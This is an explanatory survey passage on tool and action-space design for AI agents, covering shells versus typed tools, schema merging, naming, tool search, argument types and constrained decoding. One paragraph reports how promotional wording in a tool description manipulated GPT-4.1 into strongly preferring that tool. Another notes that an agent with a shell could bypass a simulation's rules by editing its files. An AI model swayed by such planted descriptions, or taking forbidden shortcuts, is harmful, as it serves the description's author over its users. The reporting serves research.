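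*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that point with four open-weight models in a single harness. Ready-made tools for files, search and web pages improved the results of models that were weak at bash. Models that were good at bash worked well without these tools and cost much less to run. This probably explains why GPT-4 Turbo needed help in 2024 that later models don't. The tools also checked edited code for errors and prevented the agent from changing files it hadn't read, so the results reflect these safeguards as well as the choice of tools.

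### Three tool sets, two kinds of task, two agents

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, ran a broader comparison. They gave each agent one of three tool sets:

- **Default:** all the tools that the agent normally has, including a shell and tools for reading, searching and editing files.
- **Shell:** bash and tools for reading and searching, but no editing tools.
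- **Code only:** a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python or bash in a session that keeps its variables between calls.

The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted every task three times with each tool set. There were 93 computation tasks, such as processing a data set, and 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench. The table compares the code set only with the cheaper of the other two, which was the shell set for computation and the default set for repairs.

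| Task and agent | Pass rate (points) | Cost | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computation, Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% | −33.6% | −2.9% |
| computation, Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% | −15.8% | −2.7% |
| repair, Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% | +26.0% | +39.9% |
| repair, Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% | −24.8% | −0.7% |

Pass rates differed by less than three points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In each row, all nine runs had the same outcome on at least 74% of the tasks. The tool set affected cost more, although only the savings of 24.6% and 19.9% were significant.

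The researchers traced Codex's saving on repairs to two causes. It combined several lookups in one script, which reduced average tool calls from 22.9 to 17.1, and it used the script to shorten long results before reading them. The longest 1% of results reached about 40,000 characters with the default tools and about 17,000 with code only.

Claude Code had to write a Python script for every edit instead of calling its editing tool, so it produced more text, especially for large edits. But on the 49 repairs that succeeded with all three tool sets, its extra cost fell from 14.4% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the extra cost therefore came from tasks where at least one tool set usually failed.

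Whether a shorter list of tools reduced costs depended on how much work the agent could fit into one call. For Codex, repairs cost the most with the shell set, 4.8% more than with the default.

The study covers only two agents, and the researchers wrote the computation tasks themselves, all in Python. They could not switch off Codex's editing tool, so they told the model not to use it, but it still did in fewer than 1% of recorded tool calls. They also could not turn off caching, the discount that providers give on recently processed text, so they adjusted the costs for it. Both significant savings remain without this adjustment.

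The study's most important limitation for action-space design is that the agent could run code with all three tool sets, so the study compares different ways to reach nearly the same states. Mak and colleagues also tested agents that could not run code. In their simulated company, agents had 60 tools with typed arguments, a shell, or both. A second benchmark had 20 typed tools and covered work in banking, consulting and law. The table gives average scores, which include credit for partly completed tasks.

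| Tools | Company, Opus 4.8 | Company, GPT-5.5 | Professional work, Opus 4.8 | Professional work, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| typed tools and shell | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

Agents with typed tools scored more than 20 points higher on the company tasks when they were also given a shell. Adding the typed tools to a shell brought no detectable gain, and Opus 4.8 processed more than twice as many tokens per company task. Together with the study by Yang, Yu and Desell, these results suggest that the choice of specialised tools matters much less once an agent can run arbitrary code. However, Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 typed tools themselves because the benchmark had none, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

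An agent with a shell can also write new tools for itself. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) lets an agent do this while it repairs software, and argues that no fixed set of tools suits every problem. Mak and colleagues gave agents a folder for keeping their own tools between tasks. In the simulated company, Opus 4.8 wrote 21 tools and reused 12 of them in later tasks, but its score did not improve.

Specialised tools also have benefits that benchmark scores don't measure. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, lists preventing destructive actions and recovering from unusual errors among the features that benchmarks don't reward. Specialised tools are also useful in a simulated world because a shell may give the agent access to the simulator itself. In the warehouse, an agent could edit the stock file instead of moving the lamps, and so reach states that the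 rules forbid. The results for shells apply best to environments that consist of files and online services, and much less to a game or an artificial town.

### Combining operations that always go together

A designer who can't offer a shell can still reduce the number of calls by combining operations. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends this for steps that agents often chain. In its main example, one `schedule_event` tool finds a free time and books it, replacing `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event`. The model reads fewer tool descriptions, intermediate results stay out of its context, and it has fewer chances to make a mistake. But putting unrelated tools under one name, as in the first section's `warehouse(operation=...)` tool, saves no calls and can lower success.

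Anthropic's engineers based most of their advice on repeated tests with the company's internal tools, including tools for Slack and Asana. The published results compare whole sets of tools before and after many changes, so they don't show the separate effect of combining operations.

The editing command in SWE-agent provides more direct evidence that combining steps helps. It replaces a range of lines and displays the result in one step, while the shell requires several commands. GPT-4 Turbo solved 10.3% of the problems without this command and 15.0% with it. Adding an automatic check for syntax errors raised the figure to 18.0%. However, these results are from a 2024 model.

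Recent models can do much of this combining themselves if they can write programs. Codex put several lookups in one script, and the agents in the simulated company typically ran four commands in each shell call. A ready-made `schedule_event` probably adds little for such agents, but it should help more in a simulation that accepts only one tool call at a time, because the model has no other way to combine steps there.

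Combining operations can also remove something the agent needs. An agent with only `schedule_event` can't find out when a colleague is free without booking a meeting, and it may not be able to choose the later of two free times. The designer could keep `list_events` as well, but Anthropic warns that overlapping tools can distract an agent. Mak and colleagues found in their tests that 60 tools that overlapped with a shell used up tokens but did not detectably lower scores. So for a recent model, keeping one redundant operation will probably do less harm than removing one that some task requires.

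Designers can use records of earlier runs to identify which operations are safe to combine. If every order in the warehouse requires the agent to move goods to a packing shelf and then ship them, one tool can do both. `count_stock` and `move_item` should stay separate even if they are often used together, because the agent uses the count to decide which shelf to take the goods from, or whether to move them at all.

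## How tools are grouped, named and shown

A tool such as `schedule_event` changes how much one call does. A designer can also change only how operations are presented, by grouping several under one tool, renaming them or asking for their arguments one at a time. Liu and colleagues tested such changes in the experiment described in the first section. Success ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema, and their detailed results show which changes lower success for which models.

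### Nine ways to rewrite a schema

Of the 2,748 requests in the study's twelve simulated domains, 585 need one native action, 1,747 combine up to six independent ones, and 416 chain three or four that depend on each other. The requests imitate everyday speech and include distracting remarks. If a call does not fit the current schema, the harness rejects it and returns an error so the agent can try again.

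Liu and colleagues call each kind of rewriting an operator. The table applies their nine operators to the warehouse.

| Operator | How the agent moves the lamps |
|---|---|
| merge | `warehouse(operation="move_item", ...)`, one tool for all three operations |
| split | `move_item_to_shelf_7(...)`, one of twelve tools that replace `move_item` |
| nest arguments | `move_item(options={"item": ..., "from_shelf": ..., ...})` |
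| rename | `stock_move_item(...)`, or a meaningless name such as `fn_1748c5(...)` |
| strip descriptions | `move_item(...)`, declared without any explanatory text |
| reorder arguments | `move_item(...)`, declared with `quantity` first |
| transaction | `begin_move_item()`, four calls that set one argument each, then `commit_move_item()` |
| reference resolution | `resolve_item("desk lamp")`, which returns a code to pass to `move_item` |
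| schema discovery | `list_methods("stock")`, which returns the available operations, then `invoke("stock", "move_item", {...})` |

Transactions, reference resolution and schema discovery need several calls per action, while the other six operators need only one. Most operators come in several versions. For example, a designer can merge all the tools or only some of them.

### Merging costs more than splitting

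Merging all the operations of a domain into a single tool lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points across the nine open-weight models. Splitting tools into more specific ones left success close to its original level, even with up to 10.6 times as many tools as the original schema, or about 150 per domain. Within that range, many specific tools are less likely to lower success than one general tool.

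The loss from merging also depends on where the merged tool expects its arguments. Liu and colleagues compared three forms, shown here for shipping order 17:

```text
flat:    warehouse(operation="ship_order", ship_order::order_id=17)
nested:  warehouse(operation="ship_order", arguments={order_id: 17})
union:   warehouse(ship_order={order_id: 17})
```

The table shows how full merging changed success, in percentage points, for five of the models.

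| Model | Original schema | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |

No form worked well for every model. Gemma-4-12B failed every request with the flat form but lost only three points with the union form. Every model lost between 19 and 73 points with the nested form, including the Qwen3.5 models, the newest open-weight models in the study.

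A likely cause of this is that the shared `arguments` object lists the fields of all operations together, so the declaration no longer shows that `ship_order` takes only an `order_id`. The flat and union forms do show it. Nesting alone does not explain the result, because wrapping the arguments of an ordinary, unmerged tool changed success by at most four points. Designers may still be tempted to use the nested form because its declaration is the shortest, at about 830 tokens compared with 1,300 for the flat form and 1,815 for the union form.

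Designers who have to merge tools should put related operations in the same one. Liu and colleagues divided all 168 operations among twelve tools, either at random or by class, with one tool for calendars, for example, and another for thermostats. When both versions used neutral tool names such as `group_01`, grouping by class raised success by 6 to 46 points over random grouping in seven of eight models. Replacing the neutral names with class names added at most ten points. Using one argument form throughout also helps, because models usually did worse with a mixture of the three forms than they did on average with each form alone.

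### Spreading one action over several calls

Transactions and schema discovery caused the largest drops in completion rate for most of the older models. Qwen3-4B completed 77% of requests with the original schema, 28% with transactions and 7% when it had to look up the operations first. The Qwen3.5 models completed between 75% and 84% with either protocol. Designers usually add such steps so that a person or program can validate or audit an action before it takes effect, but they can make a weaker model fail most of the requests it would otherwise complete.

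Extra calls do not always hurt performance. The models that could handle reference resolution did at least as well with it as with the original schema. But in a separate test on 160 tasks, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell by 86 points when it had to find a record through three successive lookups instead of one combined lookup.

The two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, had most trouble with schemas that showed the operations of all twelve domains at once. One of these schemas put the domain's name in front of each tool's name. The prefix itself was probably harmless, since Qwen3-4B scored 70% with it and 71% with the same 168 tools under their plain names. Qwen3-4B scored 77% when it received only the tools of the relevant domain.

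### How the attempts failed

Software assigned each failed attempt to one of seven failure modes.

| Failure mode | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| livelock | the agent repeats calls or questions until it reaches the turn limit |
| broken transaction | it sets a quantity in a transaction that it never opened |
| rejected and stuck | it keeps calling `move_item` after a merger has removed that tool |
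| wrong class | it looks for `ship_order` in the tool for stock |
| too few actions | it moves the lamps but never ships the order |
| too many actions | it moves the lamps twice |
| wrong arguments | it moves the lamps to shelf 8 instead of shelf 7 |

A given schema tended to cause the same kind of failure in different models. With full merging, agents had their actions rejected and got stuck, and the transaction protocol led to broken transactions. Schema discovery mostly led to wrong arguments, which are harder to catch because the simulator carries out the action without an error. Software labelled the failures, and its labels are approximate. When three language models labelled a sample of 150 failures, their majority verdict matched the software's label in 77% of the comparable cases.

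Fully merging the tools lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate from 77% to 7%, mainly because the model kept using the operations' original names as tool names. When the harness executed these calls instead of rejecting them, success rose by 69 points. A harness can help some agents by accepting a call whose meaning is clear. But a rejection gives the agent a chance to reconsider, and Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points worse on one merged schema when the harness executed its invalid calls.

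### The same changes in four existing benchmarks

Liu and colleagues rewrote four public benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, BFCL tests function calling, AutomationBench uses tools from the automation service Zapier, and MCP-Atlas uses tools offered by servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B, with each benchmark's own score in the first row and the change in points below it.

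| Schema | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 78 | 47 | 73 | 53 | 54 |
| fully merged | −16 | −30 | −67 | −44 | −26 |
| one tool per class | −2 | −10 | −41 | −29 | −40 |
| fully split | 0 | +3 | −1 | −7 | −6 |
| no descriptions | +2 | +5 | −23 | −11 | −7 |
| transaction | −10 | −10 | −3 | −4 | +1 |

Merging was again the most harmful change. Splitting tools by the listed values of an argument did little harm, but splitting them by numerical range lowered scores on AutomationBench by 23 points. Removing descriptions mattered more than in the main experiment, especially on BFCL, whose tools rely on them.

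Full merging lowered the same model's score by only one point in the main experiment. Part of the difference probably comes from the harness, which in these tests dropped invalid calls without an error message, so the agent could not correct them. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, so small differences there mean little.

### Choosing a schema, or training the model to cope with it

A designer could test each candidate schema with a few simple instructions, such as "move five lamps from shelf 3 to shelf 7". Liu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) to measure how well such a test predicts the ranking of schemas in the full evaluation. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. With 36 simple instructions, ρ was 0.57. With requests from the actual task set, it was 0.72 for 36 requests, 0.81 for about 100, and 0.92 for 800.

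Performance on simple instructions is a poor predictor of performance on longer tasks, because a model may follow a protocol once and then lose track of it. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol in 97% of the isolated instructions. With the same reliability, it would have lost about six points on the actual requests, which need 2.8 actions on average, but it lost 49.

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3-4B's performance on the difficult schemas. The simplest method was to add one sentence to the prompt explaining how to call the tools. They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct transcripts. Both training methods used 2,000 requests, which either all used the original schema or rotated through seven schemas, including the original and the other three in the table. The changes are in percentage points.

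| Schema | Untrained | Added sentence | Fine-tuning, original | Fine-tuning, mixed | Reinforcement, original | Reinforcement, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 77% | | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| fully merged | 36% | +28 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| transaction | 28% | +6 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| schema discovery | 7% | +45 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

More training on the original schema barely improved performance on the difficult ones. Mixed training fixed this, but fine-tuning on the mixture also lowered scores by 6 to 10 points on six schemas that the model had previously handled well. Reinforcement learning caused no such losses, but its success with schema discovery depended on letting the model move freely away from its starting point. In an earlier version of the experiment, a small penalty for doing so reduced the final score from 75% to 25%.

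The gains from training did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of schema change. After fine-tuning on seven changes, the model gained 8.8 points on new combinations of them but lost 2.4 points on kinds of change it had not seen. On the public benchmarks, mixed reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 3 points for schemas in the training mixture and 0.3 points for other schemas. A designer who controls the tools will usually find it easier to change the schema than to train the model.

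### Why names matter to small models

Tool names made little difference to most models in this study. When tools had meaningless names such as `fn_1748c5` but their descriptions still explained what they did, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54% to 27%, while no other open-weight model changed by more than three points.

Other tests found larger effects. Small models sometimes call a plausible tool that doesn't exist, such as `transfer_stock` in a warehouse that only has `move_item`. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, attribute this to naming habits that a model picks up from its training data. Their method, which they presented at the ACL conference in 2026, renames each tool to suit the model:

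1. The model reads the tool's description and proposes a name, 32 times, with some randomness.
2. Software counts how many of the other proposals are nearly the same as each one.
3. The proposal with the most near-copies becomes the new name. In a tie, the winner is the one closest to the name the model gives without randomness.

The count for a proposal $s_i$ is

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[d(s_i, s_j) \leq 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right],$$

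where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest proposal. Suppose a model proposes `move_item` twice and `move_items`, `relocate_item` and `transfer_stock` once each. The longest name has 14 characters, so two names count as similar if they differ by at most 2.8 edits. `move_item` and `move_items` then score 2 and the other names score 0. The harness translates the new name back to the old one, so the native action does not change.

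Lee and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Calls to plausible but non-existent tools fell by 80%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at recognising that no available tool was suitable rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool in 68.6% of 105 cases on the RoTBench benchmark, up from 58.1%, a difference of only 11 cases. Some results got slightly worse, and taking the most frequent proposal sometimes worked better than counting near-copies.

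Meaningless names hardly affected the same Llama model in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where it had at most 18 tools and could retry after an error. RoTBench has 568 tools in total, and its main test allows one attempt. Familiar names probably help most when the model is small, there are many tools to choose from and the harness doesn't correct mistakes.

### Choosing between tools that do the same thing

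A tool's position and description also influence how often a model uses it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools. The model correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. They then changed one tool's description and alternated the order. When they added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used it over seven times as often as the other tool. Combining several such edits raised the ratio above eleven.

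Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied ordinary tools without such advertising. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts, and wrote 100 requests for each group. An unbiased model would pick each service a fifth of the time. They measured the departure from this as

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|,$$

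where $K$ is the number of services and $P_i$ is the share of requests for which the model picks service $i$. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to move to another service to make the shares equal. Across seven models it averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. Applied to positions in the list instead of services, the same measure ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

Models tended to pick tools whose descriptions resembled the request. Scrambling descriptions changed the models' choices more than scrambling names did, though similarity to the request explained less than 40% of the variation. As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list all the suitable tools and then picked one at random. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool but missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

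These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be less biased. The problem still matters for social simulations. If simulated townspeople can visit either of two similar cafés, one may get more visits because of its place in the tool list. An experimenter can check this by shuffling the list between runs.

### What a large catalogue costs

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Spotify, with data for about 100 fictitious people. Agents act by writing Python code, which can call 457 operations, or APIs. According to *ProST* (2025), the 750 tasks take an average of 9.8 calls in 1.8 apps. *Position* (2026) reports that each task uses an average of 9.5 different APIs and at most 26, so a typical task needs about 2% of the catalogue. A helper app, ApiDocs, supplies documentation for the APIs, so an agent doesn't have to start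 with all of it.

Showing an agent every tool definition would use a lot of context. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 200 to 500 tokens per definition. At that rate, AppWorld's definitions would take between 91,000 and 229,000 tokens. Real definitions can be longer. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens, including 21,000 for the eleven Slack tools.

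The harness usually sends the definitions again at every turn. If tool $i$ has a definition of $\tau_i$ tokens, then $N$ tools over $K$ turns add up to

$$K\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i$$

tokens. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* estimates that 120 tools with 395 tokens each use 1.42 million tokens over 30 turns. This overstates the price, because the providers' caching discount covers any opening part of the input that has not changed. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, quotes $3 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million cached tokens for Claude Sonnet. At those prices, the definitions would cost about $4.27 without a cache and $0.55 with one. The cache doesn't free any space, however, and the model still has to choose among all 120 tools.

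### Namespaces

A *namespace* groups related tools under a common label. In the simplest version, the label is part of each tool's name, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`. Anthropic recommends this for agents with many tools and reports that whether the label came first or last in the name affected its test results, and that the effect varied by model. Liu and colleagues found that adding a prefix had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, but their tools already had distinct names. A prefix is probably most useful when two services offer tools with the same name, such as `search`.

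A namespace can also be a separate object with its own description. In OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model can start with only the name and description of each namespace and receive the functions later. OpenAI advises developers to put fewer than ten functions in each namespace. Each function remains a separate tool with its own arguments, so this grouping avoids the problems that the `operation` field causes when tools are merged.

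### Tool search and deferred loading

*Deferred loading* means that the harness leaves a tool's full definition out of the context until the model needs it. *Tool search* lets the model find it:

1. The developer marks the less common tools as deferred.
2. The model starts with a search tool and the definitions of a few common tools.
3. When it needs something else, it searches for a phrase such as "ship order".
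4. The search returns the matching definitions, and the model can call those tools in the usual way.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, loading tools on demand reduced initial context use from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI reported using 47% fewer tokens on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks without a loss of accuracy, according to The Decoder. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that on-demand loading cut a command-line coding agent's initial context use from 40% of the available context to under 5%. Developers reported all these figures for their own systems, but the token savings follow directly from the method. The gains in accuracy are less certain, and the smaller gain for Opus 4.5 suggests that newer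 models handle long tool lists better.

Searching for tools adds a step and can fail. If a tool's description doesn't match the words the model searches for, the agent may never find the tool, which leaves it with a smaller action space than the designer intended. Anthropic contrasts `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query", with `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists what it can search for and what it returns. The company recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and expects little benefit from search with fewer than ten tools.

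Tool search resembles schema discovery, which reduced Qwen3-4B to 7%, but it returns proper definitions of tools that the model can then call directly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model had to pass every operation through a general `invoke` tool that declared no argument types. OpenAI supports tool search only from GPT-5.4 onwards. GitHub's command-line agent turns it on by default for supported models and loads all tools at the start for the others.

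### Is a changing tool list unstable?

Ji, who helped build the agent Manus, advised against adding or removing tools during a task. Tool definitions are usually near the start of the context, so changing them invalidates the cache for everything that follows. The context may also contain earlier calls to tools that are no longer defined, which confuses the model and can lead it to make invalid calls. Manus keeps all definitions in place and blocks the names of unsuitable tools while the model writes its call. Its tool names begin with prefixes such as `browser_` and `shell_`, so the harness can restrict the choice to one group. Ji gives no figures for the effect on task success.

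Newer systems have largely solved the cache problem caused by adding tools. OpenAI's tool search puts new definitions at the end of the context, so the earlier text stays the same. Anthropic leaves deferred tools out of the initial text, which has the same effect. Developers of the coding agents in *Harness Engineering* also value a stable beginning. Claude Code and OpenHands, for example, separate the fixed part of their instructions from the part that changes.

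Removing a loaded tool is still a problem. OpenAI warns that it invalidates the cache from that point on, and Ji's concern about old calls still applies. Changes to the tool set can also come from outside the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an MCP server can notify the harness during a session that its tools have changed, for instance because the user has opened another type of file.

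Manus later combined a fixed list with a large catalogue. According to *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2*, its model is given about 20 core tools and reaches everything else through the shell or programs it writes. This keeps the list stable but requires a model that is good at using a shell and an environment where a shell is safe.

In a simulated world, tool search also makes runs harder to compare, because the same agent may load different tools each time. The experimenter could instead load a fixed set of tools for each task. This set should include plausible alternatives, because loading only the ten or so APIs that an AppWorld task requires would give away part of the solution.

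## Argument types, return values and error messages

After a model finds the right tool, it must fill in the arguments and interpret what the tool returns. An argument's *type* is the set of values its declaration allows. For example, the declaration of `move_item` requires `to_shelf` to be a whole number from 1 to 12. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that an agent's reliability depends first on its architecture, including typed and validated tool calls, and only then on its model, though experiments support a narrower claim.

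### What a type can rule out

Suppose that the correct call moves five desk lamps from shelf 3 to shelf 7. The table lists some ways to get it wrong.

| What the model writes | What catches it |
|---|---|
| no `quantity` at all | the list of required fields |
| `quantity: "five"` | the integer type |
| `to_shelf: 13` | the numeric range |
| `item: "table_lamp"`, which the warehouse doesn't stock | an enumeration, if the declaration lists all 40 item names |
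| `from_shelf: 7, to_shelf: 7` | nothing in the declaration, because each value is valid on its own |
| `quantity: 5`, meaning five boxes of ten | nothing |
| `to_shelf: 8` | nothing |

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, use the term *interface misuse* for calls that break the declaration and *semantic misuse* for calls that fit it but don't advance the task. They also count *execution failures*, where a call fits the declaration but the environment can't carry it out, for example because a file doesn't exist.

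Even a strict declaration allows some calls that never make sense. With all 40 items enumerated, `move_item` still accepts 40 × 12 = 480 combinations that name the same shelf twice. Enumerations also work only for short, stable lists. The list of order numbers changes constantly, so `order_id` has to remain a general string that the simulator looks up.

A numeric type doesn't include a unit. If an agent passes the text "40 gallons" to a tool that fills a fuel tank, a numeric type rejects it, but it accepts a plain 40 even if the agent meant litres and the tool uses gallons. The argument's name can help. Anthropic recommends `user_id` over `user`, and `quantity_in_units` would similarly be clearer than `quantity`.

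### Constrained decoding

A harness can check a call after the model has written it. *Constrained decoding* prevents format errors during writing, by blocking every token that would break the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which strings are valid.
2. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar permits next.
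3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and samples the next token from them.

In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, with $x$ for the prompt and $R$ for any reasoning the model has already written, the new probability of token $s_t$ is

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}.$$

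$V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of permitted tokens, and $Z_t$ is their total probability before masking. Suppose the model has just written `"to_shelf": ` and only four tokens have any probability:

| Next token | Before | Permitted? | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `7` | 0.60 | yes | 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 0.86 |
| `"`, which would start a string | 0.25 | no | 0 |
| `8` | 0.10 | yes | 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14 |
| `shelf` | 0.05 | no | 0 |

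The call will now have a valid shelf number, but it is also more likely to name the wrong shelf, because the grammar contains no information about the task.

In OpenAI's tests with complex schemas, training alone got a model to follow the schema 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. The output can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its token limit. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found on 100 requests that a grammar for the specific schema works better than one for JSON in general.

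Providers may not enforce everything a developer declares in a schema. Microsoft's *Structured outputs* listed `minimum`, `maximum` and `pattern` as unsupported in 2024, so the model could still have written shelf 13 despite a declared maximum of 12. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* also covers only part of JSON Schema, but it guarantees required fields and enumerated values. A designer can therefore list shelves 1 to 12 as an enumeration, but should still keep the harness's own check.

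Another, less obvious weakness of masking is that it looks only one token ahead. Suppose the warehouse stocks `desk_lamp` and `table_fan`, and without masking the model would write `table_lamp` with probability 0.90, `desk_lamp` with 0.08 and `table_fan` with 0.02. The first token is `table` with probability 0.92, which the grammar permits. After that only `_fan` is valid, so the agent moves table fans 92% of the time. If the software could instead keep only complete valid names and rescale their probabilities, `desk_lamp` would be chosen 80% of the time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that sampling exactly from this ideal distribution is intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

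Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make the correct answer $Y^*$ less likely if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits that answer:

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^* \mid x, R),$$

where the $Z_t$ are taken along the correct answer. The warehouse example is consistent with this, since `desk_lamp` has a probability of 8% with or without the mask. However, the proof treats all incorrect answers as equally bad, and for an agent they are not. A request for `table_lamp` would have produced an error and a second chance, whereas the request for `table_fan` succeeds and moves the wrong goods. A model that can read the 40 names in the tool schema will seldom be this confused, but constrained decoding can turn a visible error into a silent one.

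### Does a required format make models reason worse?

The proof assumes a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, but in practice asking for a format can change both. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-text answers with answers in JSON, XML and YAML. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of school maths problems in free text and 49% in JSON with prescribed fields. Accuracy on classification tasks showed no such decline and sometimes improved. Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning in its JSON responses, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

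In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, which sells structured-generation software, that the prompts were not comparable. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with constrained decoding than without it on all three reasoning tasks, including 77% against 73% on the letter puzzle. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced the advantage on two of the three tasks, with a virtual tie on the maths problems. But GPT-4o-mini fell from 93% to 66% on tracking swapped objects, so better prompts did not remove the problem for every model.

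Later experiments tested the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found a significant effect in 39 combinations of open-weight model, task and format. In 36 of these, asking for the format in the prompt was enough to produce the effect, and in the other three it appeared only with constrained decoding. Three newer closed models lost almost nothing when asked for a format, but enforcing one could still lower scores considerably, as when gpt-5.4-nano lost 59 points on maths with its output constrained to XML.

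Nguyen and colleagues compared decoding with and without constraints, using the same prompt and format. Constrained decoding did as well or better across their tests, and the most consistent gains came from rules about the answer's content, such as requiring exactly four letters in a letter puzzle.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that how much accuracy a model loses by answering in JSON depends on how much capacity it has to spare. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%. With a prose prompt that asked for the same content, Haiku lost only eight points. Fan attributes much of the drop to responses that ran out of tokens. The JSON template was long, with separate fields for the problem, the known values, the approach and each verified step. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found no loss for Haiku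 4.5 on maths in JSON, so the long template and the token limit probably matter more than JSON itself. However, GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan gave it enough tokens to finish.

Fan found that when GPT-4o-mini had to answer through a function call, it filled in the arguments without reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Letting models reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

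All these experiments used single questions, not agents that act over many turns. A call to `move_item` has only four short arguments, so the format probably does little harm if the model can reason before the call. If a harness forces a call on every turn and the model has no separate reasoning stage, the designer can add a `reason` field. This field should come first in the schema because, as Microsoft notes, the output follows the schema's order.

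### The Schema First experiment

Sigdel and Baral tested whether formal declarations help an agent complete tasks. They described the same tools in prose, in JSON Schema, and in JSON Schema with detailed error reports that identified the faulty field. All three versions came from one master description, so they contained the same information. The agent had to diagnose simulated software faults from logs, metrics and configuration files, with a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

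The model was Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is very small even for an open-weight model. It attempted eight tasks with three random seeds. After 12 runs that timed out were excluded, 276 remained.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| execution failures | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
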